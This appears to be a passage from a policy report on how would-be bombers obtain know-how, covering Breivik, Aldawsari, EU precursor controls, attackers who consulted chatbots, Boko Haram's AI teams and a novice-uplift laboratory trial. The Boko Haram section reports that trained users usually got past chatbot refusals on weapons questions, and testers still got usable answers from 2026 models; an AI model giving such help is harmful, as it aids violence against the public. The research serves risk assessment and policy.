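Norwegian customs did find one of Breivik's payments. In 2010 the World Customs Organization, at the suggestion of the United States, set up Global Shield, a project to track trade in chemicals used in bombs. An adviser at Norway's customs directorate had little time to work on the project, but he looked into a foreign company that sold such chemicals and searched for Norwegians who had paid it. On 3 December 2010 he sent 41 names to the Police Security Service (PST), Norway's domestic intelligence agency.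 Breivik was on the list because he had paid the company 121 kroner, the smallest payment of all.

Three days later the adviser wrote again. The postal service was worried about similar parcels, and the directorate for civil protection recommended telling the police. At PST, the officer who received the messages spent months looking for a colleague to take them. One section dealt with exports, not imports. Managers debated whether lawful chemicals were worth spending time on. The one specialist who was interested needed permission from his superior, who was waiting for permission from his own superior. PST gave the specialist the case on 28 April 2011, just before he went on ten weeks of leave and holiday. He had not yet dealt with the papers when the bomb went off.

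PST's chief had said her agency was not allowed to register people who had bought goods legally. According to News in English (2011), a spokesman later conceded that the agency could keep such information for up to four months while deciding whether it was relevant. The chief also wrote to the Justice Ministry that following up Global Shield's tips on private imports was not a priority.

It is harder to say whether a prompt reply would have exposed Breivik. PST argued in its review that nothing had set him apart from the other 40 people on the list. A third of those listed had criminal penalties on record and a third lawfully owned guns, so the agency would probably have concluded that it was looking at fireworks enthusiasts. The commission thought this argument assumed PST would work as it usually did. The agency looked first for people who intended violence and only then asked whether they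 had the means, so a suspicious purchase by an unknown person fell outside its routine. If it had compared the names with customs, postal and firearms records, it could have learned much more. Breivik had mostly paid in his own name and matched several of the warning signs Global Shield had circulated.

PST also doubted that visiting Breivik at the turn of the year would have given its officers a reason to investigate further. The commission observed that PST had not considered how such a visit might have affected his resolve.

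The inquiry called the handling of the tip blameworthy. It found that PST could have become aware of Breivik with better methods but, contrary to what many Norwegians expected, saw no grounds for saying that PST "could and should have averted the attacks". That seems fair. The list of 41 names was short compared with the thousands of contacts MI5 had to choose among before the London bombings, but someone would still have had to keep investigating Breivik after finding nothing alarming about him at first.

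### The street outside

The 22 July Commission was much firmer about the place where he parked. It concluded that carrying out measures already adopted could have prevented the attack on the government quarter. In 2004 a government security committee had decided to protect the building against car bombs, partly by closing the street beside it, but the street was still open seven years later. 22. juli-senteret's *The Gjørv Report* quotes the summary by Jens Stoltenberg, prime minister at the time: "Grubbegata street should have been closed. It was not."

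This finding is about protecting the building, not about preventing Breivik from making a bomb. A barrier would have kept the van away from the building, but he would still have had the bomb and might have taken it somewhere else.

The commission recommended better control of chemicals, arguing that society should make bomb ingredients harder to get because it is so easy to learn from the internet how to make bombs. The commissioners evidently did not believe that information was the scarce input. But they were lawyers, police officers and administrators choosing between remedies, and they had a practical reason to prefer the remedy they could enforce, as do the governments that guard fissile material.

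In September 2010 the European Commission proposed that sellers report suspicious purchases of certain precursors, including one that Breivik bought from a pharmacy that December. The order was so unusual that the staff had to find out how to fill it, but they accepted his explanation. The proposal became law too late to affect him, and a separate restriction on sales took effect in Norway in November 2011, four months after the attack.

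### An order in Texas

Khalid Aldawsari came to the United States from Saudi Arabia on a student visa in 2008. He studied English, then chemical engineering at Texas Tech University, and had moved to a business course at another college by the time of his arrest, according to Courthouse News. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012) summarizes what prosecutors proved at his trial. He had wanted to attack the United States for years, and wrote in his journal that he had chosen his scholarship partly because the money would help. He researched explosives and targets online and emailed the results to himself.

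In December 2010, the same month Breivik went to his pharmacy, Aldawsari bought some of what he needed without difficulty. On 1 February 2011 the supplier for his next order told the FBI that the attempted purchase looked suspicious. Aldawsari had asked for delivery to a freight company, which sent the goods back and called the police. CBS News' *Saudi gets life in prison in U.S. bomb plot* reports that the order was worth $435 and that the freight company also doubted its purpose.

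The supplier asked Aldawsari what he wanted the chemical for. He falsely claimed to be working with a university, grew frustrated with the questions, cancelled the order and tried another company. By then the FBI was investigating him, and it arrested him later that month. In June 2012 a jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, which in American law includes bombs, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

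The local US attorney, Sarah Saldaña, said that he "may well have gone undetected" without the private citizens who spoke up. The facts support her. The first seller's questions alone did not stop him, since he went elsewhere. He was stopped because somebody told the FBI, which acted at once.

To convict Aldawsari, the U.S. Department of Justice had to prove only that he had taken a substantial step towards using a bomb, not that he could have made one that worked. He wrote in his journal that he had learned how to build explosives, but this shows little more than confidence. He had some relevant education, but so did Kafeel Ahmed, the engineer whose car bombs failed in London in 2007. Nobody knows whether Aldawsari would have done better.

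The FBI received better warnings than PST did, so the two cases do not show that the American authorities were more alert than the Norwegian ones. Two companies contacted the FBI on the same day about one man, a specific order and an odd delivery arrangement, whereas PST received a list of payments that did not show what most of the people had bought. The American system also missed signs, since Aldawsari's earlier purchases had gone through without leading anyone to him.

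### Learning without a teacher

Breivik is the strongest case against the view that written information is useless to someone without a teacher. Bernard Loo and Michael Kenney, both writing before 2011, doubted that manuals alone could make someone a bomb-maker. Breivik then built a large bomb that worked, though he had not attended a training camp and had nobody to consult.

A single success shows that a lone builder can succeed with texts and no teacher, but not that this happens often. Nobody knows how many others with similar texts and no teacher gave up or failed. Aldawsari might also have failed if the police had not intervened. If one such person in fifty succeeds, the texts are far from useless, but a teacher could still improve the odds enormously.

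Instead of a teacher, Breivik had months of full-time work in a secluded place and money to replace what he spoiled or misjudged. He carried out a small test in the woods in June. People noticed him, but none of them called the police, so Kenney's dilemma between practising and staying hidden did not hinder him.

This agrees with Polanyi's view that every pupil bridges the last gap by his own effort. With enough attempts, a determined person can sometimes bridge a wider one. On that reading, Breivik acquired the tacit knowledge himself, slowly and expensively, starting from a printed text. He needed the text, but it was sufficient only because he also had the time.

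Better information would have helped such a builder, even though he succeeded without it. He was paying rent with borrowed money, and anything that shortened the work would have eased his shortage of both money and time. This is an inference from his finances, not a finding of the commission. His example also can't be extended to biological weapons, where Danzig's team thought practice matters far more.

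### How precursor controls work

Governments can't simply ban precursors, because they have lawful uses. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) therefore separates private buyers from businesses and treats some chemicals more strictly than others. It replaced a weaker 2013 regulation and has applied since February 2021.

According to *Precursors to explosives*, from the Luxembourg government's HCPN, private individuals may not buy, hold, use or import the most sensitive products. A member state may license exceptions for some of them. Applicants must show a legitimate need, and the authorities look at their background, including any criminal record, and at how they would store the product. Licences last three years at most.

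A business can still buy what it needs for its work, but the seller must check the customer's identity, trade and intended use of the product. Companies must tell the next buyer in the supply chain that a product is restricted, and they must train their sales staff.

The other half of the system is reporting, which covers a longer list of chemicals. A seller with reasonable grounds for suspicion must report a transaction, or an attempted one, within 24 hours. Online marketplaces have the same duty, and companies must also report significant losses and thefts. Each country must run a contact point that takes reports day and night. Norway had nothing like this in December 2010, when a PST officer went from section to section looking for someone to read his email.

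The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) gives the regulation two aims: to limit public access to precursors and to ensure that suspicious transactions are reported throughout the supply chain. A ban makes materials harder to get, while a reporting duty leaves them on sale but shortens the time before the police arrive. Reporting had this second effect in Aldawsari's case, though it was voluntary.

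Reporting also becomes more effective as the number of purchases grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each purchase independently has a one-in-fifty chance of leading the police to the buyer. Someone who makes 112 purchases, as Breivik did, would then have only about a one-in-ten chance of escaping notice. Real purchases are not independent, and most of his were everyday goods that no shop would report. Still, the calculation shows why modest vigilance could matter a great deal against a person who has to buy everything himself.

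American rules are looser. In a 2018 study for the Department of Homeland Security, a committee of the US National Academies found that federal controls concentrated on manufacturers, storage and transport, and left large gaps in sales to private customers, especially online. The committee compared a ban on retail sales, a licensing system and lighter measures such as record-keeping and reporting, but did not choose between them. It wanted any new rules to cover several chemicals together so that buyers would not just switch from one to another. It asked the department for a more rigorous analysis of specific proposals and recommended more support for voluntary measures in the meantime.

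Congress did not follow the study with a European-style law. In July 2023 it let the main federal programme for security at high-risk chemical sites expire, although that programme was not designed to control small retail purchases. The European scheme of bans, licences and compulsory reports remains in force in 2026, and the regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by February of that year. In the United States, a shop that becomes suspicious of a private customer still relies largely on its own judgement, as Aldawsari's supplier did.

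### Fewer attacks, or different ones

There is less evidence that controls prevent attacks than one might expect from the laws. The European Commission (2018) reported that the quantity of precursors on sale to the public had fallen since the 2013 regulation, and the European Union states in the preamble to the 2019 law that the earlier rules had helped to reduce the threat. The Commission's finding measures supply and the preamble gives the lawmakers' own opinion, so neither shows how many builders gave up.

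Attackers used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, all while the 2013 regulation was in force. The controls therefore fell well short of stopping every attacker, and these attacks were among the reasons for tightening them. But a list of attacks can't show how many were prevented. Even after the stricter law took effect, official guidelines published by Fecc (2024), the European association of chemical distributors, described the threat from home-made explosives as one that "remains high and continues to evolve".

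Many European attackers in the same years used knives and vehicles. Controls may have pushed them towards simpler weapons, but they may also have been following the Islamic State's call to use whatever was at hand. Nobody has convincingly separated the two causes.

Airports provide better evidence of displacement. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors had sharply reduced hijackings, but that terrorists then took more hostages in other ways. Precursor controls may well have a similar effect. However, hijackers and other hostage-takers want much the same thing, while someone set on a large explosion may not see a knife attack as a substitute.

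Displacement is not always a policy failure, because controls that push a would-be bomber to a less deadly weapon save lives even if they don't prevent the attack. But Breivik's crimes show why the other weapon can't be assumed to be less deadly. He had licensed guns as well as a bomb, and he killed more than eight times as many people with the guns. Controls that stopped him from building the bomb would have spared the eight people who died in Oslo, but might not have changed the attack on Utøya. The 22 July Commission recommended both better control of chemicals and a ban on semi-automatic weapons, in the same paragraph.

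## Attackers who consulted chatbots, 2025 and 2026

Anders Breivik and Khalid Aldawsari learned from texts and could not ask questions when something puzzled them. By 2025 anyone with a phone could ask a chatbot, an AI program that answers in ordinary language, and some attackers did. The analysts Broekaert and Webber, who keep a database of plots and attacks in which someone used AI for planning, reported a notable rise in such cases that year (Small Wars Journal, 2025). The plotters wanted much the same information that earlier ones had looked for on forums and websites, but they could now get guidance fitted to their own situation.

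News reports of such cases often establish only that the attacker asked a chatbot about the weapon, not whether the answer added anything to what a web search would have given him or whether it changed the outcome. Police can usually learn from his devices whether he asked. To judge what an answer added, somebody has to read it and compare it with what he already knew and could have found elsewhere. Judging whether it changed the outcome is harder still, because that means estimating what he would have done without it.

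A chat log is at least better evidence than the manuals that American investigators found in bombers' homes in the 1990s. It is dated and shows what the attacker was unsure about, while a manual may show only that he owned it.

### Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Within a week, the local sheriff announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT, and called it the first such case he knew of in the United States. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that he had wanted guidance on explosives and tactics.

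OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said at the time that he had received information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal acts. The company could read the conversation, but it had an obvious interest in describing the answers as harmless. Even public information could have been more useful to him when a chatbot selected it. A beginner in 1996 had plenty of text but no good way to tell sound advice from bad, so a program that picked out the right page from hundreds could have saved him a lot of time. It could also have misled him, since chatbots state errors as fluently as facts.

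It is hard to argue that the chatbot's answers made this attack much worse, because the only person who died was Livelsberger, who shot himself. But he may not have been trying to kill anyone else. In notes that police recovered from his phone, he described the explosion as a wake-up call and denied that it was terrorism. If he meant that, the small toll is weak evidence of how well he could have built a weapon, with or without help.

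### Palm Springs

The case in Palm Springs, California, is better documented. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic there. He believed that people should not be born without their consent. The explosion killed him, injured others and destroyed the clinic's building. The following month the FBI arrested Daniel Park, who shared his views. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025) summarises the FBI's affidavit.

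According to the affidavit, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus researched explosions on about 22 January. Park arrived three days later and stayed with him for two weeks. Shortly before travelling, Park had allegedly shipped him large amounts of an explosive precursor. During the visit the two men spent time in Bartkus's room and in a detached garage "running experiments". After the bombing, police found chemicals in the garage that are commonly used in home-made bombs. Park allegedly paid for another shipment days before the attack.

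The FBI had the chat records, so there is little doubt that Bartkus consulted the chatbot. The department named the subject of his research but did not say whether the answers were correct or whether he learned anything new from them. According to press reports at the time, agents also found a written bomb recipe at Park's home. If so, the pair had at least one other source of instructions.

The bombing came 115 days after that chat. Without the chatbot, Bartkus would still have had a partner, a supply of precursor, a place to work, two weeks of joint experiments and three more months before the attack. If he had instead had the chatbot but not Park, he would have had no precursor until he bought it himself, which the loose American rules on private sales might have let him do. On the FBI's account, then, Park looks much more important than the chatbot.

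The chatbot may still have helped. Bartkus did his research just before the experiments began, and a good answer could have told him what to try first and made the two weeks more productive. Researchers who model computer crime count AI's help at the later steps for this reason. Comparing the chat records with what the men did in the garage could show whether this happened, but the department has published no such comparison.

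No trial will establish whether either man learned anything from a chatbot. Bartkus died in the explosion, and Park died in federal custody in June 2025, three weeks after his arrest. Park was charged with material support, which was never proven, and a jury could have convicted him without deciding that question.

### Delhi

On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors how terrorists use the internet, found that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026).

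This finding again concerns whether the group asked. As McElroy reported it, it includes no comparison of the answers with other sources, and the group seems to have had several. Indian newspapers, citing investigators, reported that a handler abroad had sent one member bomb-making videos. The group also included doctors and had stockpiled a large amount of explosive material, which police seized shortly before the attack. So it had money, educated members, materials and a contact, much more than a lone beginner has.

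The outcome is also unclear because some Indian investigators suspected at first that the driver had set off the bomb early, or by accident, after the police began arresting his associates. If they were right, the arrests affected when and where the bomb exploded more than any chatbot's answer did. Any trial of the surviving suspects may provide more informative evidence, particularly if prosecutors produce the chats alongside the videos.

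### Counting the cases

*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), published in October by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, examines twelve violent plots. It counts at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 in which generative AI played some part. It opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI in the potential planning, but most details remain secret.

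A count like this is good evidence that extremists now consult chatbots, but weaker evidence that chatbots make them more dangerous, for two reasons. The first is that it can include plots in which no one had to build a weapon. In May 2025, for example, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, allegedly used a chatbot to write a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at a school. The weapon was a knife, so he did not need instructions for building one.

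The other reason is that chatbots have become common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 40 plots a year and the share of plotters who use a chatbot for anything rises from one in ten to one in two. The number of plots involving AI would rise from 4 to 20, even though the total hasn't changed and no plotter has become more capable. The rise that Broekaert and Webber found could partly reflect this. To rule it out, we would need to know whether plotters who used chatbots got further than similar plotters who didn't.

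The count may also be too low. Police don't always search for chats or publish what they find. The count also leaves out people who gave up after a chatbot refused or gave a discouraging answer, which hides whatever good the refusals do. People who found the answers so useful that they never attracted attention are missing too, which makes chatbots look less useful than they are.

### What Boko Haram's former members say

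The most detailed testimony comes from people who were hardly amateurs. Boko Haram, a jihadist movement, has been fighting the Nigerian state since 2009. About 43,000 people have died in conflict involving the insurgency, according to *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The movement's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and a group known by the initials JAS.

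Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, published a study of both in July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They named six AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and described using them before, during and after attacks. "It is like a human robot! We used it a lot," one of them said, according to ADF Magazine.

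Foreigners played a large part in this. Former ISWAP members told Juelich that operatives linked to the Islamic State visited the camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025. Some 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters attended one session. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, Chow (2026) relays a former commander's account of men gathered around a big screen while visitors coached them in using chatbots. The visitors supplied laptops, set up accounts and remained available for advice afterwards. JAS also had trainers, who came through other jihadist contacts.

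Both factions then set up special teams, which ASIS International puts at between five and twenty people each. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbot themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or team member, who asked the AI and sent back the answer. The teams also taught commanders and managed the paid subscriptions. Former members said the chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons and attacks, but that trained users could usually get help eventually.

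They credited AI with several improvements, and most of these have another possible explanation:

| What former members say AI improved | What else could have helped |
|---|---|
| More powerful explosive devices | Foreign trainers; the group's own testing |
| Use and repair of captured weapons | Manuals; fighters who knew the weapons |
| Smaller, better coordinated attacks | Lessons from earlier heavy losses |
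| Jumping army trenches on motorcycles | A film that suggested the idea; repeated practice |

On tactics, one man said the group had once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, and had since learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. An experienced commander might have concluded this without AI after losing nearly a third of his men. But armies often repeat serious mistakes, and outside advice can be useful when nobody in the chain of command wants to criticise the last attack. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists had no such source of advice, and their superiors ignored them when they objected.

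The motorcycle jumps are the clearest example of what advice could and could not do. Fighters used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around army bases. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 of them died in training and eight made the jump. A former member quoted by AFP in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* said that after repeated practice they could do it in the next attack. Polanyi used cycling as an example of tacit knowledge, and the fighters likewise had to learn the jump through practice, whatever the chatbot had taught them.

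Another former fighter gave Juelich the opposite impression. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," he said in the opening quotation of the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Both men may be right about different tasks. A chatbot's answer can prevent some errors in a task that is mostly following instructions, but very few in one that depends on balance and timing. Bomb-making presumably lies somewhere in between, and the interviews do not establish where.

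### How far the testimony can be trusted

There are good reasons to take these accounts seriously. Juelich told France 24 that she had worked on the conflict for almost a decade and needed much of that time to win people's trust. She spoke to her sources more than once on average, which let her check whether their accounts stayed the same. Members of two hostile factions independently described trainers, restricted access and special teams. Some details, such as the deaths in training, also reflect badly on the group. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find.

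The evidence that members of the group consulted chatbots is strong, but the evidence about what they learned is weaker. The interviewees were mostly describing events from a year or more earlier, and people who remember a success tend to credit whatever was new at the time. Some may have wanted to impress a foreign researcher, or to present their old comrades as more formidable than they were. Because questions were passed up to the AI team, a fighter who got good advice could not easily tell whether it came from a chatbot, the foreign trainers or the team member himself.

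The biggest problem in measuring the effect of AI is that the trainers arrived with the chatbots, so any improvement that followed could be due to either. Juelich thinks that knowledge about AI spreads between jihadist groups along the same routes that have long carried weapons skills and drone knowledge. A visitor who taught commanders to use a chatbot might well have given them advice about bombs too.

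A better test would compare camps that got the AI training early with camps that got it late, using military or medical records of attacks instead of the fighters' memories. If explosions became more powerful in each place soon after the AI training, and not where other kinds of trainers had visited, the case for AI would be much stronger. This is Rodrik's method again, and it would need dates that former members may not remember and the Nigerian army may not want to share.

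Secondary accounts disagree even about when the study's interviews took place. The Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. The Small Wars Journal article probably gives the years in which the militants used AI instead of the years of the interviews, since AFP reports that the militants used AI in 2023 and 2024 and that one man could speak about 2025.

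HSToday reports that Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. In a passage that ASIS International quotes, she goes further, writing that parallel improvements in recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communication enabled complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". But this compares several improvements with one, rather than a group that has AI with a group that lacks it.

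The passage describes a real possibility, since mediocre help with every stage might have done more for Aum Shinrikyo than perfect help with one. A chatbot will answer questions about a broken engine, a captured rifle and a map in the same afternoon. No manual covers all three, and few advisers could.

### Efficiency or new capability

People who study terrorism disagree about what this record shows. Sceptics think chatbots help terrorists do familiar things faster. Terrorists could already research targets and look up weapons online, and they have usually preferred methods that are cheap, simple and reliable. Novel or highly destructive weapons still demand skill that a chatbot's answer doesn't supply. Sceptics also point to earlier alarms, such as the warnings after 2001 about terrorist cyberattacks. No destructive cyberattack has yet been confidently attributed to a terrorist organisation.

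In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) described adoption as relatively slow and found that extremists were mainly using AI to improve existing activities. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) predicted that AI would lower barriers, including those to planning, but would not transform terrorism overnight. The Decoder reports that researchers think chatbots mostly make existing knowledge easier to find, and that they worry more about the misuse of specialised AI systems in the life sciences.

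The other view is that the sceptics have been looking in the wrong place. Before Juelich's interviews, researchers mostly inferred how jihadists used AI from what they posted in forums and messaging channels. Propaganda is easy to see there, but a team answering questions about captured weapons in a camp in Borno leaves hardly any public trace. Adoption may therefore have seemed slow to Wells partly because researchers were slow to discover it. Juelich told AFP that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought". ICCT reads her study as showing that terrorist groups already use chatbots to improve their operations, including the power of their explosives.

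Juelich has also said she thinks chatbots add step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions to what the internet already offers. Rashid Rauf made a similar point when he explained the two London attacks of July 2005, saying that only Khan's group could ask for help. If he was right that having an adviser matters, and a chatbot can do part of an adviser's work, its answers may add something important even when every fact in them is already on a website.

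Khan had also had lessons in person, though, and so had the men who used AI for Boko Haram. The Islamic State evidently thought commanders needed coaching before they could use a chatbot well, and kept helping them afterwards. Asking useful questions about a weapon seems to be a skill that depends on knowing the job. A beginner with the same program might not know what to ask, or might not notice that an answer was wrong.

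The two views are closer than they sound, because the value of "efficiency" depends on the attacker. Boko Haram controls remote territory and has been fighting for seventeen years, so saving a few weeks rarely decides whether it can attack. For a lone plotter, the same saving may determine whether he finishes a bomb before the police find him or his money runs out. Chatbots could therefore be dangerous even if they only save time. But no builder in the individual cases has yet been shown to have succeeded because of the time saved. The Palm Springs case comes closest, but the man had months to prepare and a partner.

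*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) takes a position between the two. It accepts that AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier to catastrophic terrorism, but points out that knowledge has rarely been the only limit. The success of attacks also depends on whether material and organisational barriers fall. The paper adds that some groups don't want such weapons, an obstacle that inquiries into individual plots seldom discuss. A movement that lives among a population and gets recruits and money from it may lose both if it kills indiscriminately.

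That restraint may not hold for Boko Haram. Some former members told Juelich that they were open to mass-casualty weapons, or that the group had considered them, although everything they described AI helping with was conventional. Such talk is weak evidence of a programme, but Juelich treats it as a warning. In December 2026, the summary of her article *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* called the group "just the start".

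Most of the evidence is also old. The former fighters' testimony mostly concerns chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and AI companies replied in July 2026 that their safety measures had improved significantly since then. Outside testers still got usable answers from 2026 models to roughly a third of their questions, according to DW. A trained group might now get better help than the former fighters described, because the models are more capable, or it might find such help harder to get.

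## Experiments on what AI adds for a novice

Nobody can say how much chatbots helped the attackers who consulted them, because there was no comparable attacker who tried the same thing without one. Experimenters can make that comparison by recruiting people who have never done the work, giving AI to a random half of them, and setting everyone the same harmless tasks. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their results must be due to the AI.

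The largest laboratory trial was in biology, where Danzig's team thought practice matters more than in chemistry. A system that only answers questions may therefore look less useful in biology than in a field where people can work from recipes, so the result is weak evidence about explosives.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices between June and August 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) The novices came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google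 DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology.

The five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

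Five people in the internet group completed the core sequence, or 6.6 percent. Four did so in the AI group, or 5.2 percent.

This surprised most of the people who had predicted it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from 77 people, whose median guess was 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but no special knowledge of laboratories, came closest, at 8 and 16 percent. Perhaps people who mastered a skill long ago forget how much a beginner lacks, which would fit Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, but the sample included only 17 virologists.

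The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the success rates they saw, they calculate that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect on completing the sequence, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

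Other measures favoured the AI group, though mostly by margins that chance could explain:

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the easiest core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same task, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, on average, and after fewer attempts. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. More AI users got started, and they generally got further before they stopped, but they seldom turned that lead into finished work during the eight-week trial. With another two months they might have, or both groups might have got stuck at the same difficult points.

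Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos can show skilled manual technique, which text conveys badly.

### Why the gains do not multiply

Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no benefit and even some harm, but under the model the probability of a benefit is about 86 percent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison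 they registered in advance.

The same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the whole sequence, which would have raised the internet group's 6.6 percent to about 9 percent. Applying 1.42 to each of the three core tasks overstates the model's estimate, because multiplying the three ratios gives about 2.9, or 19 percent.

One reason is that the 1.42 is a prediction for a task that the participants never attempted, drawn from a range of similar tasks, whereas the 1.32 is for the three they did attempt. AI didn't help equally with those three, and in one of them the AI group had a slightly lower completion rate than the internet group.

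The other reason is that the same people attempt every task, and some are much better than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people in every 100 pass any task with or without AI, while the other 90 have a 10 percent chance at each task without AI and a 20 percent chance with it. On a single task, AI raises the number who pass from 19 to 28, a gain of 47 percent. The number who pass all three tasks rises only from 10.1 to 10.7, because nearly all of them are among the ten who never needed help. Compounding the 47 percent gain over three tasks would wrongly suggest that AI more than triples that number.

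This is consistent with the earlier product of chances, because each of those chances is conditional on passing the previous tasks. In the invented example, AI helps more weak candidates pass the first task, so only 10 of the 28 who pass are capable, compared with 10 of 19 without AI. The average person attempting the second task is therefore less able, and much of the gain disappears. The real trial was less extreme, but its statistical model allows for differences in skill between people in the same way.

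### What the supplied laboratory leaves out

The participants were paid and had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory to order from. They had to work out what they needed, but they did not have to find a seller, explain a purchase, rent a building or hide their work from neighbours. Aldawsari, the student in Texas, failed at the purchasing stage, when a supplier reported his order.

The trial supplied the materials, which in the hurdle model sets the chance of getting them to 1. Its success rates are therefore higher than they would be for similar people who had to equip themselves, and the 5 or 6 percent who finished did not show that they could do the whole job alone. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they simplified some tasks and tested them separately, so nobody had to combine them into one working process.

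Leaving out the task of getting materials changes the ratio between the groups' success rates only if AI helps with that task, in which case the trial missed part of AI's benefit. If AI raised a builder's chance of obtaining everything from 0.3 to 0.4, for example, that alone would multiply the overall chance of success by 1.33. This is about as large as the statistical model's estimate of AI's effect on all the laboratory work, but an experiment that supplies the materials would not detect it.

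The participants also had advantages that few builders have. They could practise openly, so they did not face Kenney's dilemma between practising and staying hidden. For some of the work, they could learn within a day whether they had succeeded, while Aum Shinrikyo's biologists never really knew. But they had only 156 hours each, could not study the subject at home, and had no cause to motivate them. A fanatic with a year to work might do better, with or without AI.

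### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

Many people read the result as proof that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged that reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

The team concentrated on a core task that began with a choice made at a computer, before any hands-on work. Of the 60 AI users who ordered materials for this task, 56 ordered the right ones, but many of them had ordered several alternatives, and their notebooks showed that they went on to use the wrong ones. By the team's new count, only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve people finished the task, which is 41 percent of those 29. The original analysis implied a rate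 of 21 percent, because it compared the 12 with all 56, and this made clumsy laboratory work seem to explain most of the failures.

Of the 60 people who started, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. So even with the best AI of the day, information was a real limit for about half of them. These people had plenty of text but lacked correct advice, or the ability to recognise it.

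If correct advice had given all 60 a sound plan and they had succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a sound plan despite bad advice were presumably more able than the rest, who would likely have failed at the bench more often.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. But fixing the known mistakes doesn't make a model reliable in general. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models could adapt published procedures to new experiments, using 149 cases in which working scientists had done so. The best model, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2 percent of the marks, and the others earned between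 34 and 47 percent. A novice would often follow errors in such advice that an experienced scientist might catch.

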